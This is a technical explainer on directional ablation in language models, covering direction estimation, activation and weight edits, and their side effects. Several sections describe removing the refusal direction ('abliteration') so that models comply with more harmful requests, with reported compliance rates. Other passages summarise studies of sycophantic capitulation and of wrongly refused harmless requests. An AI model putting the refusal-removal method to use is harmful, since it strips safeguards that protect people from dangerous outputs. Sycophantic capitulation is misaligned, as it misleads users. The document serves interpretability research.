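# Directional ablation: removing a learned direction from a language model, and its side effects

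## Directions inside a language model

In directional ablation, a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output) that is associated with some behaviour, such as answering in French or writing in a cheerful tone, and removes it. The model can then no longer carry a signal along that direction. The edit needs no retraining and can be applied either to the activations each time the model runs or once to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The best-measured case is refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same for any behaviour.

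### From text to logits

Nearly all current chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token 1777. The model then looks up the vector for each number in a table called the embedding matrix. From here on, the model handles only vectors, one for each token position.

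That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the vector at "cat" five words earlier. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) treats each position on its own and passes its vector through a wide bank of simple non-linear units, the neurons. Both blocks end in the same way, by adding their output to the stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps for position $i$ at layer $l$ as

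$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_{1:i}$ means that attention has access to the current position and the ones before it, but to none after it.

Since blocks only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier blocks have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself. Whatever a block writes at layer 5 is still there at layer 30 unless a block in between adds its negative. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads erase earlier output in this way.

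The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times as many upstream neurons as dimensions. Anything an edit removes from the stream therefore comes from space that these neurons share.

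The model normalises the stream before each block. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that could be folded into the next block's matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the block receives the stream's proportions but not its absolute size. Removing a large component therefore causes the division to scale up everything that remains.

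After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, such as "sleeps" after "the cat", appends it to the text and starts again. An edit to the stream can change what the model writes only by changing the logits.

### What a direction measures

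The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So to find a concept in the stream, researchers look for a direction, a vector of length 1 that may point anywhere.

The dot product tells how much of a direction an activation contains: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Take a toy stream with three dimensions, an activation (2, 1, 3) and a direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. If the direction stands for positive sentiment, this activation lies two units towards the positive side. A result of −1 would put it on the negative side, and 0 would mean that the activation has no component along the direction at all. In Braun's notation every activation $z$ splits into two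 parts,

$$z = z_{\perp} + \alpha \hat{f}, \qquad \alpha = \langle z, \hat{f} \rangle$$

with $\hat{f}$ the direction, $\alpha$ the strength of the concept and $z_{\perp}$ everything perpendicular to it. For sentiment or size, which come in degrees, a larger $\alpha$ has an obvious reading. For categories such as languages or animals it is less clear what twice as much would mean.

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. In these embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general claim about neural networks, now known as the linear representation hypothesis: an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The paper's argument is largely that most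 of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature stored in a curved arrangement would take several layers to recover.

The same work explains how a stream can hold more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. To test whether networks use this, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny ones to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own axis and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. They call this superposition. It causes interference,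 meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. If it does carry over, hardly any direction in a language model represents only one concept.

### How far the linear picture holds

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of that literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

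The strong version has counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and the numbers they use for two-digit addition in a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, including evidence from sentiment, grammatical gender, latitude and longitude, and political leaning. But it is close to unfalsifiable, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset instead. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

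A study of a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, described in the survey, shows that finding a direction can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use dot products, to recover the board from the model's activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead defined the feature as whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, accuracy on the same model and board rose to 99 per cent. Someone looking for a "black" direction would have found a poor one and might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

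Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that a feature is readable from the activations, not that the model uses it later in its computation. Ablation helps test whether it does. If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, something downstream depended on that direction, though the change alone doesn't show what.

The word "direction" is also ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out. In its illustration, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but a probe can still recover each feature perfectly because each feature's probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. The best probe for a concept may therefore point in a different direction from the vector that represents it, in which case removing one direction is a different edit from removing the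 other.

Braun concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that some features are close enough to a direction, over a useful range, to be worth treating as one. That seems right, and it makes ablation worth trying. But removing a direction without side effects also requires it to be perpendicular to every other direction that matters, and often it isn't. Braun cites earlier work in which pushing a model towards positive sentiment had the unexpected side effect of making it refuse fewer harmful requests.

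### Removing, adding and retraining

Activation addition is a related method that adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, to strengthen a behaviour or, with a minus sign, to weaken it. It shifts every reading along the direction by the same amount, whereas ablation sets every reading to 0. Suppose one text has a sentiment reading of 2 and another has a reading of −1. Adding three units of the direction gives 5 and 2, so both texts look more positive and the gap between them is unchanged. Subtracting two units gives 0 and −3, which also preserves the gap. Ablation gives 0 and 0, so the later layers can no longer tell the two texts apart along that direction.

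Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs the direction, while addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce it. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on refusal, adding their direction at a single layer but ablating it at every layer and token position so that no later block could write it back. Weight orthogonalisation makes the ablation permanent by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they can no longer write along the direction.

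Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a trained model, continues its training on examples of the wanted output, adjusting the weights, often all of them, in many small steps. Ablation needs no such examples or training steps, only an estimate of the direction. This estimate usually comes from the difference in means, which is the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't. Ablation therefore takes little compute. However, a developer can write whatever the model ought to keep into the objective used for fine-tuning, while plain ablation has no objective and includes no check for what else lies along the removed direction.

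### Where the technique came from

Researchers were removing directions from word vectors before chatbots became the target. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" and found that a single direction accounted for most of the differences within them. They subtracted it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but kept the gender of words such as "queen" and "father". Between 2020 and 2023 this grew into a field called concept erasure, which aimed to hide an attribute from any linear classifier. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) argued that removing one hand-picked direction was not enough. They trained a classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated this for 35 rounds. *Better Hit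 the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) returned to a single projection, computed from the averages of the two classes, and reported similar protection with less disturbance to the remaining space. *LEACE* (2023) showed that linear classifiers can do no better than guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. It also gave a formula for the smallest edit that achieves this and applied it at each layer of a language model. Arditi and colleagues then removed directions to change a model's behaviour rather than to hide information. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals and whose addition made the model refuse harmless requests. Since then hobbyists and developers have applied the weight edit to many open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, and have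 published the results under the name "abliteration".

Arditi and colleagues described the effect on the models' other capabilities as minimal. If so, that is surprising, because thousands of features share too few dimensions in the residual stream for each to have its own, and every block rescales what it receives. The finding may hold only for some abilities or some directions, or it may appear to hold only because nobody has measured the right thing. It is therefore unclear how far one can remove a single direction from a language model without changing anything else.

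## How a direction is found

To find a direction, researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour they care about and, ideally, in nothing else, then compare the model's activations on each set. Sentiment is a convenient, harmless example because changing two words can turn a positive review into a negative one. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) inserted either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated") into a short film review and left the rest of the text unchanged.

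### From two averages to one direction

Suppose the model reads each review and we record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the adjective. Every review then gives one activation. In a toy stream with three dimensions, two positive reviews might give (5, 4, 10) and (3, 6, 10), which average to (4, 5, 10). Two negative reviews might give (2, 0, 9) and (0, 2, 11), which average to (1, 1, 10). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). In symbols,

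$$r = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average activations of the two sets.

All four toy reviews have a large third entry, which disappears in the subtraction. Real activations also share a large component, called the common mode, regardless of the prompt. It cancels completely only if both sets contain the same amount of it, which the method doesn't guarantee.

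The length of the difference vector is the distance between the two averages. Ablation doesn't use this length, but activation addition often does. Arditi and colleagues added the full vector, so one addition shifted a harmless prompt's activations by the distance between the averages.

One reason to start with the difference in means is that it is the only single direction whose removal makes the two sets' average activations equal, as *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) proves. Once the averages are equal, the *LEACE* result on concept erasure implies that a linear classifier can do no better than guess which set an activation came from. However, the model may not use the same information that a classifier can detect.

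The choice of token position matters because models move information between tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads copy sentiment from emotional words to commas, full stops and neutral nouns such as "movie", and later heads read it from there. On real film reviews that a 2.8-billion-parameter model had classified correctly, ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Ablating it only at the commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points. Ablating random directions at every token changed the result by less than 1 per cent.

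The best layer varies too. Sentiment directions estimated from the template reviews transferred best to real reviews when taken from the middle of the network, whereas the signals that encode which language a model is writing in are strongest near the end. Researchers therefore usually compute a difference in means at many layers, and sometimes at several positions, which produces a long list of candidate directions.

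### Probes, principal components and sparse autoencoders

The difference in means is one of several estimators. The weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell the two sets apart can also serve as the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which the activations vary most. Tigges and colleagues compared these methods with clustering and distributed alignment search. Clustering splits the activations into two groups without using the labels and takes the line between the group centres. Distributed alignment search trains the direction to maximise the change in the model's answer when readings along it are swapped between a positive and a negative review.

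| Estimator | Cosine with difference in means | Words labelled correctly | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 80% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 89% | 16.8% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 81% | 12.3% |
| Clustering | 0.83 | 78% | 14.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.87 | 86% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | – | 0.6% |

The cosine is the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the next column, the researchers had GPT-4 classify the words with the most extreme readings along each direction as positive or negative. The last column shows how often swapping the readings of two real review phrases reversed the model's answer. The first two columns come from GPT-2 small and the last from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the columns don't all describe the same model. Both models are tiny by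 current standards.

All the estimators found roughly the same direction, and Tigges and colleagues interpret their results as noisy versions of a single direction. But the probe labelled words better than the difference in means did, without flipping more reviews. Only the method trained on the model's output was much better at flipping reviews, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit its training data or push activations into regions they don't normally occupy.

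PCA has a weakness that this test doesn't reveal. Researchers often take the difference between the two activations in each pair, then use PCA to find the main axis of those differences. Standard PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is the direction we want, and finds only how the differences vary around it. Suppose one pair differs by (3, 4, 5) and another by (3, 4, −5), because the positive review was longer in the first pair and shorter in the second. The average is (3, 4, 0), which represents sentiment, but the main axis is (0, 0, 1), which represents review length. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. Subtracting the average then leaves no variance, so the first component is undefined, even though that vector is the obvious answer. PCA also returns an axis without a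 sign. The procedure in *EasySteer* (2025) compares the average readings of the two sets and flips the vector if the positive set has the lower average. The sign matters for addition but not for ablation, which gives the same result for a direction and its negative.

PCA works well when the two sets are very different, because the contrast between them is then the largest source of variation. In three chat models, Dang and Ngo found cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.99 between the refusal direction and the first principal component of the pooled activations.

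Sparse autoencoders provide directions without starting from a contrast. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a large sample of activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature direction, and the researcher chooses among them after training. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) chose features for individual languages. For a language such as Portuguese, they collected the features that were active on all of 100 sentences, and found that nearly all of them were also active on strings of random tokens. These features respond to things like punctuation and whitespace. Removing them left fewer than five features per language.

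A feature that is reliably present when the model reads Portuguese usually has nothing to do with Portuguese. A difference in means can avoid mistaking such a feature for a Portuguese one, because it subtracts the mean of a second set of texts, but this works only if the second set contains the feature too.

### Separating the classes or changing the behaviour

Separation between the two sets is a poor basis for choosing among the candidate directions because, although it is easy to measure, it poorly predicts the effect of removing a direction.

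In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used probes partly because probe accuracy seemed to offer a way to choose where to intervene without testing every location. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, focusing on cases where a model drops a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, their probes detected such cases with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3 per cent in the MLP blocks. They then used the probe directions to steer the model away from this behaviour. Without steering, 42.6 per cent of the model's answers after the user's challenge were correct. Steering along the MLP probe's direction gave 39.6 per cent, worse than the 45.1 per cent from a random direction. The residual-stream probe's direction gave 46.9 per cent. Only directions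 in selected attention heads had a clear effect, raising the figure to 53.6 per cent. These experiments added directions rather than ablating them, but they show that a direction that detects a behaviour accurately may be of little use for changing it.

A small calculation shows how this can happen for ablation. Suppose the average positive and negative activations differ by (4, 1), and individual reviews vary around those averages with variance 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best linear classifier divides each entry of the difference by the variance along that axis, which gives the direction (0.25, 1). It relies mostly on the second axis because readings there are less noisy, even though most of the difference between the classes lies along the first. Ablating the classifier's direction therefore leaves 88 per cent of the distance between the two averages, while ablating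 the difference in means removes all of it.

Dang and Ngo found this with refusal. They compared many ways of estimating a direction, including linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that adjusts for scatter as in the example above. On Gemma-2-9B, the discriminant direction separated harmful prompts from benign ones much better than the difference in means did. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.95, against 0.71 for the difference in means. But it was the least effective estimated direction to ablate on all three models tested. After the edit, the models complied with 23.8, 16.2 and 2.9 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with 51.2, 32.1 and 15.4 per cent for the difference in means. Ablating a random direction gave 12.5, 11.2 and 2.1 per cent, about the same as no edit. Dang and Ngo explain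 that removing the discriminant direction mainly changed the scores of tokens unrelated to refusal.

This result comes from one sample of prompts and from edits to the last layer alone, where a direction can affect the output only through the next token's score. In a separate test, some directions that Dang and Ngo fitted to generated text did even worse. Still, the result agrees with the sycophancy experiment, which used a different behaviour, different models and a different intervention.

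The sounder method is to test each candidate. Arditi and colleagues tested theirs on prompts they had left out of the averages. They looked for a direction that reduced refusal when ablated, caused refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. The last condition matters because ablation acts on every text the model processes, including text unrelated to the target behaviour. If the model's activations on recipes and code also have large components along a direction, removing it changes how the model processes them too. A common measure of this disturbance is KL divergence, which compares the edited model's next-token probabilities with the original's.

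Wong and colleagues applied the same two criteria to languages. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they ablated the two strongest features for a language and measured how well the model then predicted text in that language and in others. Removing the Portuguese features made the model much worse at predicting Portuguese but hardly affected its predictions of other languages. The results for German were similar. Ablating the English features, however, did almost nothing at most layers. They suggest that the model's general concepts are so entangled with English that no small set of features represents the language by itself.

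### A capitulation direction that disappeared

A direction can also appear to separate two kinds of response when it doesn't. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* examined whether a readable signal could change behaviour, but Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found almost no such signal. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged the answers in one of four ways, such as claiming expertise or asking "Are you sure?". The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases, respectively. Aamir and Bin Adil searched the residual stream just before the second reply began for a direction that distinguished these flips from cases where the model kept its answer.

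In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the difference in means seemed to work. The AUC was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but it was suspiciously uniform across layers, at 0.7 or higher in every one. Each conversation had been included in the average of its own class, and the stream has 1,536 dimensions, about thirty for each conversation. With so many dimensions, including an example in its class average is enough to make it look closer to that class, even if the labels mean nothing.

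The control was to leave out all the conversations about one question, compute the direction from the rest, and score only those left out. Leaving out one conversation at a time would not have been enough, because conversations about the same question share most of their text. With this control, the pilot AUC fell to 0.53. The uncorrected AUC also fell, from 0.79 with 52 conversations to 0.62 with 355, as one would expect if the signal had come from too little data.

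Aamir and Bin Adil also shuffled the labels within each question twenty times and repeated the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels could produce. On the full data, Qwen scored 0.582, barely above the threshold of 0.574 derived from the shuffles, and Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Both scores were below 0.70, the minimum they had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly separated prompts with a challenge from prompts without one in both models, so it could find a direction where one existed. But that test was easy, since length and format alone largely distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

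The result conflicts less with the 99.6 per cent probe than it first seems to. The examples that Genadi and colleagues print include the model's second reply, so their probe may partly detect an apology already in the text. Aamir and Bin Adil examined the model before it had written one. They also used smaller models and tested only one position and one estimator.

The researchers had decided to run an ablation only if the direction passed, so they never ran one. This rule saves effort, but it can exclude directions whose removal would change the behaviour. To give way to a user, a model presumably needs some signal that the user disagrees. That signal may be just as strong when the model keeps its answer as when it changes it. Removing the signal could then reduce capitulation, even though the signal doesn't separate the two outcomes. The study is good evidence against relying on directions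 that have been checked only on the data they came from, but weaker evidence that no linear edit could affect the behaviour.

### What else a contrast contains

Even a direction that passes every check on new data may represent the wrong thing, because the difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose the positive reviews are all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants. If sentiment contributes (3, 4, 0) to the difference and topic contributes (0, 0, 5), the estimated vector is (3, 4, 5). Two film reviews that differ only in sentiment, by (3, 4, 0), will differ by (1.5, 2, −2.5) after this direction is ablated, so 71 per cent of the original distance remains. Part of the remaining difference lies along the topic axis, where the reviews did not differ before, so later layers may treat a change of sentiment as a change of subject.

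The usual way to find a refusal direction is to contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two sets differ in topic, in how strongly the model represents them as harmful, and in whether it refuses. Because a chat model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, the labels alone are not enough to separate harm from refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying exceptions: harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses and harmful requests that it answers. They read the activations of three chat models at the last token of the request and at the last fixed formatting token after it. Activations for wrongly refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position, but resembled those for refused requests at the second. The differences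 in means at the two positions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions also act differently, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No", which is correct, to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly", although nothing suggested that the request now looked more harmful to the model. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction thus seems to be tied more to declining than to assessing the request.

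The token position therefore matters for an edit. Removing a direction that captures only refusal should leave the model able to recognise a harmful request, for example when someone asks it to moderate a forum. If the direction also contains perceived harm, removing it may damage that ability. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk while refusal directions are much alike, so a narrow set of prompts could give a direction that fits one kind of harm and misses others. They used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested these directions by adding them, so the consequences for ablation are an inference.

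A direction meant to capture refusal can mainly track topic instead. Dang and Ngo got such a direction when they used activations from the replies to harmful and harmless prompts instead of from the end of the prompts. Ablating it left the models refusing about as often as before, even though its cosine similarity with the direction that worked was about 0.5.

Closely matching the contrasted examples makes it less likely that a direction will capture an unrelated difference between them. Aamir and Bin Adil compared cases where the model changed its answer with cases where it kept its answer to the same question, so that a direction for "questions about geography" could not be mistaken for one for capitulation. In a second experiment, Dang and Ngo used short stories that implied an emotion without naming it, and contrasted the stories for one emotion with stories on the same topics for three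 others. The happy direction acted on words such as "joyful" and "delighted". The angry direction acted mostly on closing quotation marks, because angry characters shout. When Dang and Ngo ablated the angry direction, anger appeared in the narration instead of the dialogue.

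## Removing a direction from activations and from weights

Once a researcher has a direction, removing it from an activation takes one line of arithmetic. The dot product gives the activation's reading along the direction, and the edit subtracts that much of the direction:

$$x' = x - s\,\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{r}$ is the direction and $s$ is the strength, which is 1 for full removal. For the toy sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (3, 1, 2), the dot product is 2.6, so the activation's component along the direction is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose dot product with the direction is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. The third entry stays at 2 because the direction is 0 there.

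The edit multiplies the reading by 1 − *s*, so other strengths weaken, reverse or amplify it:

| Strength | Edited activation | Reading | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (amplification) | (4.56, 3.08, 2) | 5.2 | 5.85 |
| 0 (no edit) | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 (partial removal) | (2.22, −0.04, 2) | 1.3 | 2.99 |
| 1 (full removal) | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 | 2.69 |
| 2 (reflection) | (−0.12, −3.16, 2) | −2.6 | 3.74 |

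At strength 2, the activation's reading along the direction changes sign but keeps its size, so the later layers receive an equally negative reading for a positive text. Dang and Ngo use negative strengths to amplify a behaviour. Unlike activation addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount, this method leaves an activation with a reading of 0 unchanged at any strength.

Repeating a full removal has no further effect, because the reading is already 0. Edits at other strengths compound when repeated. Two rounds at strength 0.5 leave a quarter of the original reading, and two reflections restore the original activation. Since researchers usually make the edit at many points in the model, strengths other than 1 are harder to interpret than they appear in the table.

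### Why one layer is not enough

Arditi and colleagues made the edit at every token position and twice in each layer, before the attention block and before the MLP block, because later blocks can add the component back. Suppose the edit leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2) at layer 10 and the MLP block at layer 11 then adds (1, 0.5, 0). The reading rises from 0 to 1, and every layer from 12 onwards can use it. The MLP block can restore the component even if its input lacked it, because other directions in the stream may still encode that the review is positive.

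*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models switch between ways of responding, estimates a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projects it out at all 80 layers. It also tests the same edit with a random direction. On two test sets of 50 items each, the random edit left the target behaviour almost unchanged (19 and 23 cases, compared with 21 and 23 without an edit) but altered the text of 42 and 44 responses. Removing even an irrelevant direction at every layer can therefore change the model's wording.

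The edit has to cover every position because attention lets a token draw on earlier ones. While generating text, a model caches vectors called keys and values, which it computes from the stream at each position and reuses when processing later tokens. If we edit only the newest position, attention can still bring in sentiment from an earlier comma. The same problem arises if we switch the edit on halfway through a conversation, because the cache still contains vectors computed before the edit.

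Dang and Ngo point out that an edit after the last block never enters the cache, because no attention block reads the stream after it. The edit can influence later tokens only by changing which token the model picks next. This makes its effect much easier to calculate, but all the earlier layers still have the direction and can act on it.

### Editing the matrices instead

Weight orthogonalisation gets rid of the extra step at run time by changing the matrices that write to the stream. Each such matrix $W$ has one row for every dimension of the stream and turns a block's internal vector into the vector that the block adds. The edit is

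$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} W)$$

The matrix $W$ with rows (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 0) turns two internal numbers into three stream entries. For the direction $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the product $\hat{r}^{\top}W$ multiplies each row by the matching entry of the direction and adds the results, giving 0.6 × (1, 2) + 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 2). These two numbers are how far each input pushes the stream along the direction. Multiplying them by each entry of the direction gives the rows of the matrix to subtract, which are (0.36, 1.2), (0.48, 1.6) and (0, 0). The edited matrix has rows (0.64, 0.8), (−0.48, −0.6) and (1, 0).

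For the input (1, 1), the original matrix outputs (3, 1, 1), which has a reading of 2.6. The edited matrix outputs (1.44, −1.08, 1), which has a reading of 0. Ablating the direction from (3, 1, 1) gives the same result. The edited matrix gives a reading of 0 for every input because every output is a combination of its columns, and both columns are perpendicular to the direction.

Every row of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of (0.6, 2), and every column is a multiple of the direction. Such a matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns has 67 million entries, but 20,480 numbers are enough to specify the edit: the 4,096 entries of the direction and the 16,384 entries of $\hat{r}^{\top}W$. The edit may slightly change nearly all of the 67 million entries.

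Both edits are easier to picture if we rotate the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the algebra showing that rotating the stream doesn't change a model's behaviour. If $Q$ is the rotation, we multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ and each matrix that reads from it by $Q^{\top}$, and the two cancel before the block's non-linear step. So we can rotate the toy stream to make its first axis the sentiment direction. The activation (3, 1, 2) becomes (2.6, −1.8, 2), and ablation sets the first entry to 0. The matrix's first row becomes (0.6, 2), and weight orthogonalisation sets that row to 0. The edited model has as many dimensions as before but can no longer use one of them.

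In some models, a particular direction can be removed without side effects. Standard layer normalisation starts by subtracting the mean of the stream's entries, which ablates the direction whose entries are all equal. Every block therefore discards this direction before using the stream. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses this to simplify attention heads, since subtracting the mean from everything a matrix writes leaves the normalised stream exactly the same. This subtraction is a case of weight orthogonalisation. It doesn't have the same guarantee with RMSNorm, a common variant that divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean. We also can't expect to avoid side effects when removing a direction that was chosen because the model uses it.

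The effect also depends on which side of the matrix we project. The edit $(I-P)W$ removes a direction from the matrix's output, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P=\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}$ projects onto the direction. The edit $W(I-P)$ uses a direction in the matrix's input space and stops the matrix from responding to it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that this second edit deletes one term from what a component adds to the residual stream, but the remaining terms may still point partly in the same direction as the deleted one. In the toy matrix, removing the first input direction changes the output for (1, 1) to (2, 1, 0), which still has a sentiment reading of 2.

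### When the two edits agree

If we edit everything that writes to the stream, changing the weights has exactly the same effect as ablating the activations everywhere. To prove this, we number the writes in order, with the embedding as write 0, the first attention block as write 1, the first MLP block as write 2, and so on. Let $A = I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}$ be full ablation, so that $Ax$ is the activation $x$ after ablation. Let $W_k$ be the matrix of write $k$, and let $b_k$ be its bias, a constant vector that the block adds whatever the text. Let $t_k$ be the vector that the block computes from the stream at the current and earlier positions and then multiplies by $W_k$.

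With activation edits, the stream $y$ develops as

$$y_k = A\,(y_{k-1} + W_k t_k + b_k)$$

and with weight edits, the stream $z$ develops as

$$z_k = z_{k-1} + A W_k t_k + A b_k$$

Both begin with the same ablated embedding, so $y_0 = z_0$. Now suppose that the two streams agree at every position up to write $k-1$. The next block then receives the same input in both models and computes the same $t_k$. The stream $y_{k-1}$ has a reading of 0, so ablating it again does nothing and $Ay_{k-1} = y_{k-1}$. Ablating a sum is also the same as ablating each part and adding the results. Therefore

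$$y_k = A y_{k-1} + A W_k t_k + A b_k = y_{k-1} + A W_k t_k + A b_k = z_k$$

The streams therefore also agree after write $k$, and repeating this step for each later write shows that they agree through to the logits. Arditi and colleagues give the argument for a single write. The argument holds however complicated the attention patterns or neurons are, because the edit changes only the last, linear step of each block.

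The proof requires editing every component that writes to the residual stream: the embedding matrix, the positional embedding matrix if the model has one, the output matrices of all attention and MLP blocks, and all output biases. If left unedited, even a small bias such as (0.5, 0, 0) adds 0.3 to the sentiment reading of every token. Activation ablation must also be applied after the final MLP block, or that block's output will reach the logits unablated.

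For the weight and activation edits to match, the strength must be 1. Suppose the embedding contributes 4 units along the direction and the next two blocks contribute 2 each. At strength 0.5, the weight edit halves each contribution once, leaving 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 units. The activation edit halves the running total after each write, giving 2, then (2 + 2)/2 = 2, then 2 again. It leaves half as much because it halves the earlier contributions again after each later write.

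Activation and weight edits also match only if every layer uses the same direction. Some methods use a different direction for each layer. In that case, an activation edit at layer 20 removes everything that earlier layers wrote along layer 20's direction, whereas a weight edit at layer 20 affects only what that layer writes.

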